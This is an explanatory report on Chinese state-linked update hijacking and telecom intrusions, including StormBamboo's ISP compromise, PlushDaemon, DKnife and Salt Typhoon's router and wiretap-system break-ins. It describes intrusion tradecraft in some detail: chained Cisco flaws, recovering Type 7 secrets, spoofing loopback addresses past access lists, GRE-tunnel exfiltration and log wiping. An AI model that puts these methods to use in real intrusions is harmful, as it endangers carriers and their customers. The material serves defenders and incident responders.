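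Some programs check updates less strictly. The security company ESET (2023) examined an updater for Tencent QQ, a popular Chinese chat program. The updater downloaded files over unencrypted HTTP and computed each file's hash, a short fingerprint of its contents. If the hash matched the one in the server's earlier reply, the updater ran the file. The server encrypted that reply, but every copy of the updater contained the key. Anyone who could forge the reply could include the hash of their malware, and the updater would run it.

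Another security company, Volexity, found hackers choosing programs that used plain HTTP and did not properly check signatures. Age may explain some of these gaps, since one hijacked updater dated from 2012, when plain HTTP was still common. That updater was itself signed but did not check the files it downloaded. In other cases the weak point was an add-on. The video player 5KPlayer, for example, looked for a new version of a separate download tool every time it started.

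### LuoYu and the addresses nobody could control

In 2020 the Russian security company Kaspersky discovered that an updater for PPTV, a Chinese video program, had installed spyware called WinDealer. Kaspersky's *WinDealer dealing on the side*, published in 2022, attributes the spyware to LuoYu, a group that mostly targets foreign diplomatic organisations, academics and companies in China. The updater requested a file that was normally harmless, but on rare occasions it received WinDealer instead.

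Most spyware contacts a server that its operators control, but WinDealer contacted a random IP address from two China Telecom ranges, one assigned to Tibet and the other to Guizhou province. Kaspersky counted 48,000 addresses in these ranges and found it very hard to believe that the hackers controlled even a large part of them. Another version contacted a misspelled Microsoft address that did not exist, though it was designed to receive a reply.

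Kaspersky concluded that the hackers could watch the traffic and insert their own replies. When an updater requests a file, the attacker tries to answer before the real server does. If the real server answers first, the attacker can try again, because the updater will soon send another request. The hackers interfered only with plain HTTP, which suggests that they could not break HTTPS.

Kaspersky could not determine how the hackers had gained this position. It suggested they might have hacked routers inside China Telecom's network or on the way to it, used an unknown method of signals intelligence, or had access to police equipment at internet providers.

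### Evasive Panda and Blackwood

ESET found a similar case in January 2022, in which updates for Chinese programs had been installing MgBot since 2020. Only the group Evasive Panda was known to use this spyware, which could record audio, log what people typed in QQ and copy their message history. Most of the victims in China belonged to one international non-governmental organisation.

ESET considered two explanations. Evasive Panda might have broken into Tencent's update servers and picked its targets there, as another group had apparently done earlier to a Hong Kong software company. In that case, only five of the more than 100,000 users visible to ESET received malware. Alternatively, Evasive Panda might have intercepted the traffic in transit. Tencent could not confirm whether the full download address was legitimate, and ESET did not settle on either explanation.

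In January 2024 ESET described another group, Blackwood, which had hijacked updates for QQ, the office program WPS Office and the typing program Sogou Pinyin. The group's spyware sent stolen data towards addresses belonging to the Chinese search company Baidu, apparently so that the hackers could intercept it on the way. ESET found no sign that the hackers had tampered with DNS lookups. It suspected that they had hidden a program on routers or gateways in the victims' own networks, but did not find one.

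One victim was on a British research university's network. Baidu has servers outside China, so traffic to it from Britain may never pass through a Chinese ISP. ESET therefore thought the hackers were probably intercepting traffic close to their victims.

### The internet provider in the StormBamboo case

In August 2024, Volexity provided the first firm evidence of an ISP compromise. In 2023 it had investigated several infections of Windows and Mac computers by Evasive Panda, which it calls StormBamboo. When programs on these computers looked up their update servers, they received the address of a hacker-controlled server in Hong Kong.

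Volexity first suspected the victim's firewall. It had already seen a possibly related group use a hacked firewall to forge answers to name lookups. But this time the false answers came from further upstream, at the ISP. The ISP examined the main devices that routed its customers' traffic. The false answers stopped as soon as it rebooted equipment and took some of it offline.

For 5KPlayer, the hackers' server offered a new version of the download tool with a few malicious lines in the middle of one file. Those lines downloaded a file that looked like a picture but contained spyware for either Windows or macOS. On one Mac, the hackers later added a browser extension that copied the victim's cookies to a Google Drive account, including those that keep a user logged in to websites.

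The timing is strong evidence that the hackers were working through the ISP's equipment, and Salt Typhoon's router tampering shows that Chinese hackers can take control of a carrier's equipment. However, Volexity and the ISP could not identify the compromised device, so they did not learn how the hackers got in or what software they used. Volexity did not name the ISP or its country. TechRepublic's *StormBamboo Compromises ISP to Spread Malware via Updates* quotes a comment that nobody knows whether the group entered other ISPs, because this is hard to detect from outside.

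Volexity's case confirmed that Evasive Panda could hijack updates by intercepting traffic, and Volexity wrote that it also confirmed ESET's suspicion about how MgBot reached its victims. But the earlier infections in China may have worked differently. ESET recorded those downloads as coming from addresses it believed were Tencent's own. False DNS answers would normally have sent the computers to other addresses, so the hackers must have altered the traffic in another way or broken into Tencent's servers.

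Singapore's communications regulator, IMDA, responded to the Volexity report with an advisory, *StormBamboo uses Internet Service Providers to deploy DNS poisoning campaign*. It recommended DNSSEC, which adds signatures to DNS answers. DNSSEC helps only if the domain's owner has signed it and something other than the compromised ISP checks the signature. It would not stop an attacker from replacing the update file during the download.

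### The same attack from a computer or a router

Hackers can also falsify lookups without access to an internet provider's network. ESET's *TheWizards APT group uses SLAAC spoofing to perform adversary-in-the-middle attacks* (2025) describes how the group TheWizards did this from a single infected computer on the victim's network. Five times a second, its tool, Spellbinder, broadcasts a message identifying the infected computer as a router for IPv6, the newer version of the internet's address system. Windows machines with IPv6 switched on then start sending their traffic to that computer. When one of them looks up a name on Spellbinder's list, which includes services from Tencent, Baidu and Xiaomi, the tool replies with the address of the hackers' server.

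In 2024 the group used this method on QQ. The false instructions contained a link to the malware and a hash, but the signature field was blank. The method only helps hackers who have already infected one machine and want to spread to others nearby.

PlushDaemon, another group, intercepts traffic on routers. According to ESET's *PlushDaemon compromises network devices for adversary-in-the-middle attacks* (2025), the group probably breaks into them through software flaws or weak or default passwords. It then installs the program EdgeStepper, which sends every name lookup to a DNS server the group controls. If the lookup concerns software updates, that server replies with the address of a hijacking server. When Sogou Pinyin checks for an update, the hijacking server directs it to download a file from what appears to be Sogou's own site. The router redirects that request too, and Sogou Pinyin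 receives malware.

From the victim's computer, this looks much like an attack inside the ISP, because in both cases the false answers come from outside the machine. ESET knew PlushDaemon used routers because it had obtained the group's EdgeStepper tool, but it had no such tool from Blackwood.

### Notepad++ and its hosting company

In 2025 hackers hijacked updates for Notepad++, a free text editor, by breaking into the company that hosted its website rather than users' internet providers. From June, they redirected update requests from selected users to malicious servers. Rapid7's *Chrysalis, Notepad++, and Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the hackers did not get in through a flaw in the editor. But older versions did not check updates thoroughly enough, a weakness that the developers fixed in December, according to The Hacker News (2026).

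The hackers lost access to the server on 2 September, when the hosting company updated it. They still had the passwords for some internal services until 2 December and might have used them to keep redirecting users, according to a company statement quoted in Help Net Security's *How state-sponsored attackers hijacked Notepad++ updates*. This would explain the hackers' activity that Kaspersky detected in October. Kaspersky (2026) found only about a dozen targeted machines, although the hackers replaced their malware, servers and delivery methods roughly every month.

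Researchers disagree about who was responsible. Rapid7 blamed the Chinese group Lotus Blossom, with medium confidence. The security researcher Kevin Beaumont blamed Violet Typhoon, also Chinese, and described the targets as telecommunications and financial companies in East Asia. Kaspersky's list of targets includes a financial organisation in El Salvador, so Beaumont and Kaspersky may be describing different parts of the operation.

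### DKnife, a toolkit for watching subscribers

*Knife Cutting the Edge* (2026), by network equipment maker Cisco's research team Talos, describes a more elaborate toolkit called DKnife. Hackers had used it since at least 2019, and its control servers were still running in January 2026. DKnife's seven programs run on a router or gateway and inspect all traffic passing through. Talos found 185 files with instructions for hijacking apps, mostly Chinese ones. DKnife can also block traffic from antivirus products, steal email passwords and report what people are doing, such as making a WeChat call, searching a map or using the encrypted messenger Signal.

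To read encrypted email, DKnife presents the victim's device with a false certificate. The device should reject it unless someone has already tampered with its settings. Talos thought malware on the device might do the tampering but had no evidence that it did.

DKnife's operators could keep a watchlist of subscribers, identified by a device's hardware address or a customer's broadband login name. DKnife also tries to get a list of these login names from what is probably a router's management page. When it cannot find a mobile subscriber number in the traffic, it uses a built-in one from China Telecom. These features would be useful inside an ISP, where many customers' traffic passes through one device, but Talos did not establish where DKnife was installed.

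Talos was highly confident that DKnife's operators were linked to China. The word "dianke" appears repeatedly in DKnife's code, which may be a clue to its supplier. A Chinese company called Dianke Network Security Technology has connections to TheWizards. ESET calls the company a "digital quartermaster" to TheWizards, because the group's server offered Android phones a spying program that another publication had traced to Dianke. ESET notes that Britain's NCSC lists Tibetans and Uyghurs among the program's main targets. Talos also found TheWizards' malware on a server set up like DKnife's, which suggests that the two groups of tools share developers or operators.

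### Which interceptions took place inside a provider

The StormBamboo case is the only one in which hackers are known to have compromised an ISP. The Notepad++ hackers worked through a hosting provider, which carried none of the victims' other traffic.

| Case | Known victims | Point of interception | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| LuoYu | Mostly in China; a few in Germany, Austria, the US, the Czech Republic, Russia and India | Possibly China Telecom's network | Inferred from the malware's behaviour |
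| Evasive Panda, 2020–2021 | Gansu, Guangdong and Jiangsu provinces in China; one victim in Nigeria | Unknown | Two competing explanations |
| Blackwood | A small number in China, Japan and Britain | Probably near the victims | Inferred; no interception tool found |
| StormBamboo, 2023 | Several organisations, locations unpublished | An ISP | False lookups stopped when the ISP took equipment offline |
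| TheWizards | Philippines, Cambodia, United Arab Emirates, mainland China, Hong Kong | An infected computer on the local network | Tool recovered |
| PlushDaemon | US (2019), Taiwan (2021, 2024), China (2021–2024), Hong Kong and New Zealand (2023), Cambodia (2025) | A router or similar device | Tool recovered |
| Notepad++ | About a dozen machines in Vietnam, El Salvador, Australia and the Philippines, by Kaspersky's count | A hosting company | The developer's and host's accounts |
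| DKnife | None identified; probably Chinese speakers | A router or gateway, location unknown | Tool recovered |

### Lawful access to networks inside China

Hackers working for a Chinese agency might not need to break into a Chinese carrier, because the agency could order the carrier to cooperate. Kaspersky allowed for this when it wrote that LuoYu's access to police equipment might be "legitimate or fraudulent". ESET likewise wrote that Evasive Panda could have reached an ISP's backbone by legal or illegal means.

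The idea fits LuoYu best. Anyone who could watch China Telecom's network could collect data sent to random addresses on it. The victims abroad do not rule this out, since data sent from Germany to an address in Tibet also has to enter that network. Foreign diplomats in China are also an obvious target for the country's security services.

But a hacked router near the victim would give much the same result as access to a central network, because it handles every outgoing packet whatever its destination. The China Telecom addresses are weaker evidence than they appear, because Spellbinder also gives its victims two China Telecom addresses, supposedly for DNS servers, although it intercepts traffic on the local network. LuoYu would have needed many separate footholds to intercept traffic locally in seven countries, so access to a central network is the simpler explanation, though not the only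 one.

The evidence is weaker for Evasive Panda's victims in China. They were using China Telecom's networks, but so do many people in China, and ESET called this "a small coincidence". In the Blackwood case, ESET's reasoning about Baidu's foreign servers makes a Chinese ISP's involvement less likely. The StormBamboo hackers were probably intruders, since the ISP helped Volexity investigate and its work on the equipment ended the attack.

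Nobody has published direct evidence of lawful access, such as an order to a carrier or a device found in its network. If LuoYu had such access, rebooting routers would not have kept the group out. Kaspersky advised routing traffic through another network with a VPN, an encrypted connection to a server elsewhere, but noted that VPNs may be illegal in some countries. Signature checks would still work against a cooperating carrier, unless the authorities could also compel the software's maker to sign the malware.

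## How Salt Typhoon moved through telecom carriers, 2021 to 2025

Salt Typhoon is a Chinese hacking group that broke into phone and internet carriers in many countries from at least 2021 and copied traffic from their routers. In the United States it also reached the carriers' wiretap systems. Investigators have published much more about its methods, including which router settings the hackers changed, than about StormBamboo's work inside an internet provider.

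Most of the technical detail comes from two documents. In February 2025, Cisco Talos, whose parent company made many of the routers involved, reported on break-ins at American carriers. The joint advisory by agencies from 13 countries followed on 27 August and drew on investigations in several countries up to July (CISA, 2025). The agencies do not equate the activity they describe with Salt Typhoon's, so some of the methods may belong to other Chinese hackers.

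### What each kind of router offers an intruder

The hackers concentrated on large backbone routers, which each carry many customers' traffic, but also targeted provider edge and customer edge routers. On a provider edge router, an intruder can separate one ministry's or company's traffic from everyone else's. A customer edge router can also give an intruder a way into the customer's own network.

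The NSA and its partners found that the hackers had recorded traffic from particular customers of internet providers. The hackers might also take over a device whose owner did not interest them if it gave them a route to someone who did.

Most of the published evidence concerns Cisco devices. But Talos saw the hackers working across equipment from several manufacturers, and the agencies suspect the hackers may also target Fortinet and Juniper firewalls and Nokia routers. Few routers run antivirus software. Most have built-in tools for copying and redirecting traffic, which engineers need to find faults, and a hacker with administrator rights can use them too.

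### Breaking in and adding ways back

On some routers, the hackers logged in with a valid username and password. They also guessed weak logins, such as "cisco" for both the username and the password. On other routers, they exploited a flaw that the owner had not patched. Attackers can combine two Cisco flaws, both public since October 2023. The first affects a web page for configuring the router and lets an outsider create an administrator account without logging in. The second lets that account take full control of the router's operating system.

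Salt Typhoon's hackers often attacked many exposed devices at once. They connected from rented servers and hijacked routers, which the agencies could not match to any publicly known relay network.

Once they controlled a router, the hackers added their own addresses to its access lists, which specify which addresses may connect to it. They often used a list numbered 20, or 50 or 10 if the carrier already used 20. They also created new accounts, switched on extra remote-login services and added their own login keys. On some large Cisco routers, they turned on a login service, normally off, that gives direct access to the Linux system beneath the router's usual software.

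Many Cisco devices also include Guest Shell, a small Linux environment where engineers can run their own programs. The hackers used it to run tools and store recordings. By default, the router's own log does not show what a program does inside Guest Shell.

Each of these changes works independently. Patching the original flaw doesn't remove the added account, and the login key may still work after the carrier deletes that account.

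### Capturing administrators' logins

A large carrier's routers check each login with a central server, often using a protocol called TACACS+, because storing every engineer's password on every router would be impractical. An engineer can then use one account across a large part of the network, which is convenient but also attracts hackers.

When an engineer logs in to a carrier's router remotely, the router sends the username and password to a TACACS+ server in a message whose body is encrypted with a secret that the router and server share. The server decrypts the message, checks the password and accepts or rejects the login. A hacker who controls that router, or another one on the way to the server, can record the message with the router's own diagnostic tools.

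The hackers can't read the recording without the shared secret, but the router needs the secret too and keeps it in its configuration file, which the hackers usually copy early on. If the file stores the secret in an old Cisco format called Type 7, anyone with the file can recover it, because Type 7 only disguises the secret. In at least one case the agencies examined, the router used this format, so the hackers could have decrypted the recorded logins on their own computers. The agencies recommend Type 6, which protects stored secrets with modern encryption.

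Some configuration files also store passwords for the router's own accounts in Type 7. Others use Type 5, a scrambled form that cannot be reversed but is weak enough for hackers to test guesses against it until one matches.

Defenders stopped the hackers in the agencies' case before they could go further, so the case does not show which accounts the recorded logins would have opened. Talos found the hackers using the same method elsewhere, capturing login traffic together with the shared secrets, and considered it almost certain that they wanted more credentials.

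In their second method, the hackers changed the router's settings so that it treated one of their machines as the login server. The next engineer to log in could then send a password straight to them, so they didn't need to decrypt other people's traffic.

### From router to router and carrier to carrier

A configuration file also helps the hackers plan where to go next, because it lists the router's connections and the networks they lead to. Carriers often collect these files with automated programs such as RANCID, which logs in to network devices and archives their settings. RANCID therefore needs an account that works on every device it backs up. Where the hackers found an account like this, they used it to find and enter other devices.

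They also abused SNMP, a protocol for monitoring and configuring devices remotely. Older versions rely on a shared password called a community string, and many of the compromised devices still used well-known ones such as "public" and "private". A hacker who knows a string that permits changes can alter settings on every router that uses it.

Talos describes a way around the access lists that should limit this movement. A switch or router can have a loopback address, a virtual address that does not belong to any physical port. The hackers repeatedly changed this address on a switch they controlled, then used it as the source address for connections to other devices. If the next device's access list allows the new address, the connection goes through and appears in the log to come from an approved machine inside the network.

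The agencies note that administrators rarely log in to one router from another. A carrier that watches for such logins could therefore notice the hackers even if they use a genuine password.

Talos also saw the hackers use a device at one carrier to attack a device at another, and in several instances it believed that the first carrier was only a way to reach the second. LIMINAL PANDA had also moved between carriers, but through the systems that handle roaming phones. A former US official told Bloomberg that Salt Typhoon used SS7, a phone signalling protocol, for some early reconnaissance, but that official and another said the hackers did not get in that way (Gallagher, 2026, *US Was Warned of Telecoms Risk Years Before Salt Typhoon Hack*).

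Other Chinese hackers use methods similar to Salt Typhoon's. *China-Linked Hackers Turn Cisco Routers Into Covert Network Gateways* (Ofonagoro, 2026) describes how a group called Fire Ant compromised Cisco routers, the machines that manage them and login systems to create hidden paths into other networks. A carrier that finds altered routers should not assume from the methods alone that Salt Typhoon was responsible.

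### Copying traffic and getting it out

The hackers could have a router record selected traffic in a file, which suits short recordings such as administrators' logins. For continuous collection, they could use mirroring, which sends out a live copy of the traffic. Depending on the router, the copy can go to another port on the same device, to another device in the carrier's network, or through a tunnel to a distant machine. The hackers could also change the router's routing table so that the traffic itself passed through equipment they controlled.

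It is still unclear how the hackers chose which traffic to collect on a compromised device. In the advisory, the agencies ask victims for any insight into this.

The hackers used programs they had written themselves to move encrypted archives of stolen files from the carrier's network to other machines, where they prepared the archives for export. One program could also record traffic, and its version number, V20240816, looks like the date 16 August 2024.

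The hackers often sent the data out through tunnels. They could build these with Generic Routing Encapsulation (GRE), a standard feature of Cisco routers. Businesses use GRE for private networks, so another tunnel may not look suspicious on a busy carrier's router. Some of the tunnels also caused routers to log the hackers' activity under a local address instead of their real one.

The agencies were especially concerned about peering links, over which two networks exchange traffic directly. A carrier may place few limits on the kinds of data that cross such a link, so the hackers could send stolen data to a neighbouring network without using the routes that the carrier watches most closely. They also hid transfers among the heavy traffic of proxies and other shared gateways. In at least one case, they moved data back to China through GRE tunnels and MPLS, a system of labels that carriers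 use to direct traffic across their backbones.

A US congressional investigation raised the possibility that Chinese carriers' equipment in the United States had helped Salt Typhoon. The House Select Committee on China's *Stranger Pings* (2026) found that China Mobile, China Unicom and China Telecom had kept a large presence in the country after losing or failing to obtain licences, and argued that this presence "could have facilitated" the attack. In data from the days when the campaign became public, China Mobile International's network appeared at least 192 times in routes to Salt Typhoon's servers, according to The Next Web's *Chinese carriers never left US networks, House report says* (2026). The committee did not consider this definitive and did not allege that China Mobile's American staff knew of the hacking.

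The 192 routes are weak evidence of China Mobile's involvement. A route shows how traffic can reach a server, but not what the traffic contains or whether the carrier knows who is using the server. A large international carrier appears in routes to many servers it has nothing to do with.

### JumbledPath and the missing logs

Talos found a custom program called JumbledPath in Guest Shell on some Cisco Nexus devices. It lets an operator record traffic on a Cisco device remotely and hides the connection between the two. MITRE's *JumbledPath* (2025) dates the program's use to at least 2024.

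JumbledPath lets the hackers record traffic on a router that accepts connections only from inside the carrier's network. The operator gives it a chain of devices, and it connects through each in turn until it reaches one that the router accepts connections from. It then starts the recording, compresses and encrypts the result, and sends it back through a different chain. Along the way, it tries to clear the logs and interfere with further logging.

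An investigator examining the target router would see, at most, a connection from a neighbouring device. To trace the operator, the investigator would have to work back through the chain one device at a time, and each device may have lost its logs. The devices may also belong to different carriers, which would all need to cooperate. The hackers also built relay chains with Stowaway, a freely available tool, so a carrier without JumbledPath could still have the same problem.

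JumbledPath was built for Linux on a common type of processor, so it could also run on other manufacturers' equipment, but Talos does not report finding it on any of it.

The hackers also removed evidence by hand. They deleted logs, stopped routers from sending copies to a central server and sometimes restored earlier settings to hide their changes. They often switched off Guest Shell when they finished. These measures cannot erase entries that have already reached a separate, protected server. Talos therefore advises carriers to look for gaps or unexplained drops in log volume, as well as suspicious entries.

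### How did the hackers first get in?

Researchers agree on much of what the hackers did inside carriers' networks, but not on how they got in. On 13 February 2025, Recorded Future's *RedMike (Salt Typhoon) Exploits Vulnerable Cisco Devices of Global Telecommunications Providers* described attacks that used the two Cisco flaws from 2023. Cisco told the trade publication Cybersecurity Dive that it had not been able to validate the claims. On 20 February, Talos reported that it had found no evidence that Salt Typhoon was using those flaws.

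The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Cyber threat bulletin*, issued with the FBI, later described a similar attack on a Canadian carrier. The joint advisory then listed both flaws among those the hackers had used.

| Source | What it examined | What it found about entry |
|---|---|---|
| Cisco Talos | Break-ins that became public in late 2024 | One likely use of a Cisco flaw from 2018; valid credentials in every other case |
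| Recorded Future | Traffic involving the hackers' servers, December 2024 to January 2025 | Attempts on more than 1,000 Cisco devices; seven compromised, linked to five providers |
| Canadian Centre for Cyber Security | Three devices at a Canadian carrier, February 2025 | Use of the first 2023 flaw to copy settings from all three; a tunnel added to at least one |
| NSA and partners | Government and industry investigations up to July 2025 | Five known flaws in Cisco, Ivanti and Palo Alto Networks products; no zero-days |

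Fewer than one per cent of the more than 1,000 targets are confirmed break-ins. Recorded Future's Jon Condra told Cybersecurity Dive that the company had confirmed successful attacks only at the five providers, but could not rule out others. The hackers seem to have chosen their targets. Recorded Future found more than 12,000 Cisco devices with the vulnerable kind of web page open to the internet, and the hackers attacked about 8 per cent of them, mostly ones associated with carriers. Another thirteen devices were linked to universities, which the hackers possibly targeted for their telecommunications research.

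The Canadian case makes Recorded Future's account much more convincing, because investigators found the same flaw and the same kind of tunnel on a carrier's own devices. The advisory, to which Cisco Talos contributed, strengthens it further. Cisco has a commercial interest in blaming stolen passwords rather than flaws in its products, but that is not a good reason to dismiss Talos's finding about the earlier break-ins, which Talos investigated directly.

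Both accounts can be right, because they cover different periods. Talos found that in one case the hackers had kept their access for more than three years, so they must have entered by early 2022, well before the 2023 flaws became public. Of the five flaws in the advisory, only the Cisco one from 2018 was public by then. Unless the hackers had a zero-day, which the agencies have not observed, they must have used the 2018 flaw, a stolen or weak password, or some other known weakness that investigators have not identified.

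The two methods may also be parts of one operation. Hackers who exploit a flaw at one carrier and copy a router's settings may find a password that works at another carrier, where investigators would see only a valid login. Talos does not know how the hackers obtained the first credentials in every case. Infosecurity Magazine's *Salt Typhoon Exploited Cisco Devices With Custom Tool* attributes the first credentials to living off the land, but the methods Talos describes require access to a device, so they explain only how the hackers got more passwords after the first.

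The researchers may also have been watching partly different hackers. CrowdStrike had already confused different hackers in the LightBasin case, and Talos itself saw widespread abuse of the 2018 flaw that appeared unrelated to Salt Typhoon.

The agencies call the hackers' initial access a "critical information gap". To fill it, investigators would need to know the date of the first login at each carrier, which account was used and how that account was created. They could then check whether the password had appeared in settings stolen from another carrier. The hackers deleted logs, so some of this information may be lost, but copies on central servers and old backups of router settings could still help.

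Patching known flaws would remain the most urgent advice even with better records. Fixes for the 2023 flaws had been available for more than a year when Recorded Future saw the attacks. Condra said patching is difficult for large companies, which have to test each fix and may need to interrupt service to install it. Even so, the agencies say the weaknesses the hackers exploited were avoidable, and the absence of zero-days supports that view.

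### The three companies named

The advisory links the operations to at least three Chinese companies:

- Sichuan Juxinhe Network Technology
- Beijing Huanyu Tianqiong Information Technology
- Sichuan Zhixin Ruijie Network Technology

All three companies supply the Ministry of State Security and the Chinese military, according to an NSA statement, but the agencies do not say what each company did. A supplier might break into networks itself, write the tools or rent the servers.

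The US Treasury sanctioned Sichuan Juxinhe on 17 January 2025 for direct involvement in hacking American carriers and internet providers, Recorded Future reports. The Treasury also said China's Ministry of State Security had strong ties to several hacking companies, including this one. Recorded Future saw further attacks on 23 January, six days after the sanctions.

The hackers' knowledge of Cisco equipment may come partly from formal training. MITRE records that Salt Typhoon has hosted and attended courses on foreign-made technology, including Cisco's Network Academy.

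### Why partial evictions fail

The agencies warn that a carrier can make matters worse by repairing an altered router as soon as it finds one. The hackers usually have several ways in, so they may return through another account, key or device. If they have captured administrators' passwords, they can also log in to the repaired router as one of the carrier's engineers.

The Salt Typhoon hackers may also notice a carrier's repairs. They used carriers' own monitoring tools to watch for changes in router settings, and broke into mail servers and administrators' accounts to find out whether anyone had detected them. APT10 had done much the same to Hewlett Packard Enterprise's response team during Cloud Hopper. Once warned, the Salt Typhoon hackers can hide their remaining access at that carrier and at others that have not yet discovered them.

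The agencies recommend finding the full extent of the intrusion first and then removing all the hackers' access at once, while keeping the plans off any system the hackers might be reading. But an established intrusion will probably include repeated, large-scale theft, which continues while the defenders investigate. The agencies leave each carrier to weigh that loss against the chance of removing the hackers completely. The decision is particularly hard for a carrier with missing logs, because it cannot be sure it has found every compromised device, however long it investigates.

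## What Salt Typhoon took, and how carriers and governments responded, 2024 to 2026

Salt Typhoon's break-ins at American carriers became public in the autumn of 2024. That November, the FBI and CISA confirmed that the hackers had stolen customers' call records, accessed the private communications of a limited number of people (mostly in government or politics), and copied information covered by court-ordered surveillance requests.

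### The known victims

Cybersecurity Dive reported in early December 2024 that Salt Typhoon had breached eight American telecommunications companies, and the count later rose to at least nine. Gallagher names Verizon, AT&T and Lumen among them. Underhill (2026), in *T-Mobile Cuts Network Cable to Stop Salt Typhoon Hackers*, adds Charter Communications and Windstream, and SC Media's *T-Mobile cybersecurity staff cut cable to expel Chinese hackers* (2026) adds the satellite company Viasat. T-Mobile also found intruders on its routers but says it stopped them before they reached customers' data.

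The worldwide total is less certain. Underhill reports at least 200 compromised organisations in 80 countries. The trade site it-daily attributes the 200 figure to the FBI but applies it to American companies alone. If that is right, the worldwide total must be higher. By December 2024, several hundred organisations, some outside telecommunications, had received warnings of possible compromise, according to a Nextgov/FCW article reposted by Malware News as *FBI asks public for tips about Salt Typhoon telecom hacks*. That figure is not a count of confirmed victims.

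According to a *New York Times* report summarised in IEEE ComSoc's *WSJ* (2024), Microsoft spotted the campaign, and some companies might still not have known about it without Microsoft's help.

### Call records, conversations and wiretap requests

| What the hackers obtained | Whose | What is uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Call records | A large number of people, many of them in and around Washington | How many people |
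| Calls and text messages | A "limited number" of people, mostly in government or politics | Who they all were, and how much the hackers heard or read |
| Information about court-ordered surveillance | People under investigation by US agencies | Which cases, and how complete the information was |

In December 2024, White House security adviser Anne Neuberger said officials did not yet know how many Americans were affected, partly because the hackers had been careful (Fortune, 2024). Press accounts have unofficially put the number of people whose records were taken at more than a million or, in a Bloomberg passage quoted in OODA Loop's *T-Mobile Cyber Staff Chopped Cable After Finding Chinese Hack*, at "millions of Americans".

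The concentration around Washington makes the records more valuable than their number suggests, because the region is full of officials, contractors, lobbyists and journalists.

Far fewer people had their conversations intercepted. According to Insurance Journal (2024), they included Donald Trump and JD Vance, soon to be president and vice president, and members of Kamala Harris's staff. The FBI did not publicly identify any victims, so these names come from press reports. Senator Mark Warner, then chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, told *The Washington Post* that the hackers had been able to listen to calls in real time. The *Post* passage appears on the mailing list of NANOG, a North American association of network engineers.

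In February 2026 FBI official Michael Machtinger said the hackers were probably keeping the stolen data "in perpetuity" for later use, and that the FBI did not know exactly what China intended to do with much of it, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Chinese telecom hackers likely holding stolen data ‘in perpetuity’ for later attempts* (2026). Evicting the hackers does not remove the copies they already have, and old call records can stay useful for years, for example if a junior official who appears in them is later promoted.

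### How a court-ordered wiretap works

The Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act of 1994 (CALEA) requires American phone companies to build their networks so that they can carry out lawful surveillance requests. An agency still needs separate legal authority, usually a court order, to conduct a wiretap.

Suppose the FBI suspects an engineer at a defence company of passing secrets to a foreign diplomat, and a judge approves a wiretap on the engineer's phone. The FBI sends the order to the carrier, where an authorised employee enters the phone number into the lawful intercept system. That system makes the carrier's switches copy the engineer's calls, and a delivery server forwards the copies to the FBI while the phone keeps working normally. Some orders cover only call details, such as numbers and times.

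Lawful-access systems are among the most sensitive in a carrier's network, and usually only a few employees can use them, according to a press description that Tsai quotes in *China Possibly Hacking US “Lawful Access” Backdoor*.

If the diplomat's government obtained the list of tapped numbers, it would learn that the FBI had found its source. It could warn the engineer, break off contact or use the engineer to feed the FBI false information. An agent missing from the list might be safe to keep using, although one carrier's list covers only its own customers. Axios' *What you need to know about the Salt Typhoon hack* reports that Jamil Jaffer, a former White House official, said the breach could be "a counterintelligence failure of the highest order".

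The FBI and CISA statement mentions only the copying of information, not hackers entering numbers of their own to start new wiretaps. Nextgov/FCW reports that the hackers used the intercept systems to target senior politicians' communications, but they could also have copied that traffic on the carriers' routers. The public evidence does not show which method they used for which person.

### Did the hackers come in through the wiretap systems?

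In an early report in October 2024, Axios wrote that Salt Typhoon had reportedly gained access to Verizon, AT&T and Lumen "by exploiting systems used for lawful wiretapping". The privacy group EPIC (2025) still gave much the same account the following March.

The FBI gave a different account in December 2024, when a senior official said the hackers had reached the wiretap environment but had not necessarily used it to get in. At two victims, investigators found that the hackers had explored other parts of the network before moving to the CALEA system and the devices around it, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Chinese telecom espionage began with ‘much broader’ aims, officials say* (2024).

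The hackers most probably reached the wiretap systems after entering the carriers by other means. The later technical investigations by Cisco Talos and in the international advisory support the FBI's account. Both describe entry through routers, and neither describes a wiretap system as the way in. Axios relied on the first press reports, which appeared before any forensic findings. The FBI does have a reason to defend CALEA, because it relies on the law for its own wiretaps. Its official also described only two victims, and the words "in all cases" allowed for a different route elsewhere.

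News organisations reported in March 2026 that the FBI was investigating a breach of one of its own surveillance systems. A breach there would not help settle how the hackers reached the carriers' equipment two years earlier.

### The argument over mandated access

Security researchers had warned about CALEA for decades. Schneier, in *China Possibly Hacking US “Lawful Access” Backdoor*, calls the wiretap systems backdoors and notes that the security community has pushed back against them for years. Researchers argue that equipment able to tap any customer will work for anyone who gains control of it, and that CALEA puts this equipment in every carrier, including those that protect it badly. According to Reason, Joe Mullin and Cindy Cohn of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, thought the systems Salt Typhoon penetrated probably existed because of "wrong-headed laws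 like CALEA".

Law enforcement agencies reply that a court order is useless if the carrier cannot carry it out. Congress passed CALEA because digital phone networks were making wiretaps harder, and investigators use wiretaps against spies as well as drug traffickers. On this view, carriers should protect their wiretapping equipment better. The FBI's account of the two victims supports this argument because, according to that account, the original failure was elsewhere in the network.

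The researchers' argument, however, depends on what an intruder finds in the wiretap system, not on whether the hackers came in through it. CALEA explains only part of the damage. Without it, carriers would still keep call records for billing, and their routers would still have tools for copying traffic. The law matters most for the third loss, because it led carriers to build systems that hold details of many secret investigations. Even without CALEA, a carrier that conducted wiretaps would need some record of whose phones to tap, though perhaps not one that hackers could reach over the network.

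The FBI has made its own position harder to defend. After the hack, according to EPIC, it recommended for the first time that Americans use end-to-end encrypted messaging instead of ordinary texts. Only the sender's and recipient's devices can read such messages, so neither a hacker inside the carrier nor an FBI agent with a wiretap order can read them.

### T-Mobile and the cut cable

T-Mobile's security chief, Jeff Simon, told Cybersecurity Dive that the company began searching for Salt Typhoon in the summer of 2024 and found nothing for months. That November, its staff noticed suspicious activity on some of its routers.

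The activity seemed to come from a T-Mobile router at a data centre in California, which was communicating with another company device near T-Mobile's headquarters in Bellevue, Washington. But employees found the California router switched off, according to PhoneArena's (2026) account of a Bloomberg interview with Simon. They traced the connection to another provider's router in Chicago. The hackers had disguised it as the California router, so the Bellevue device accepted its connection.

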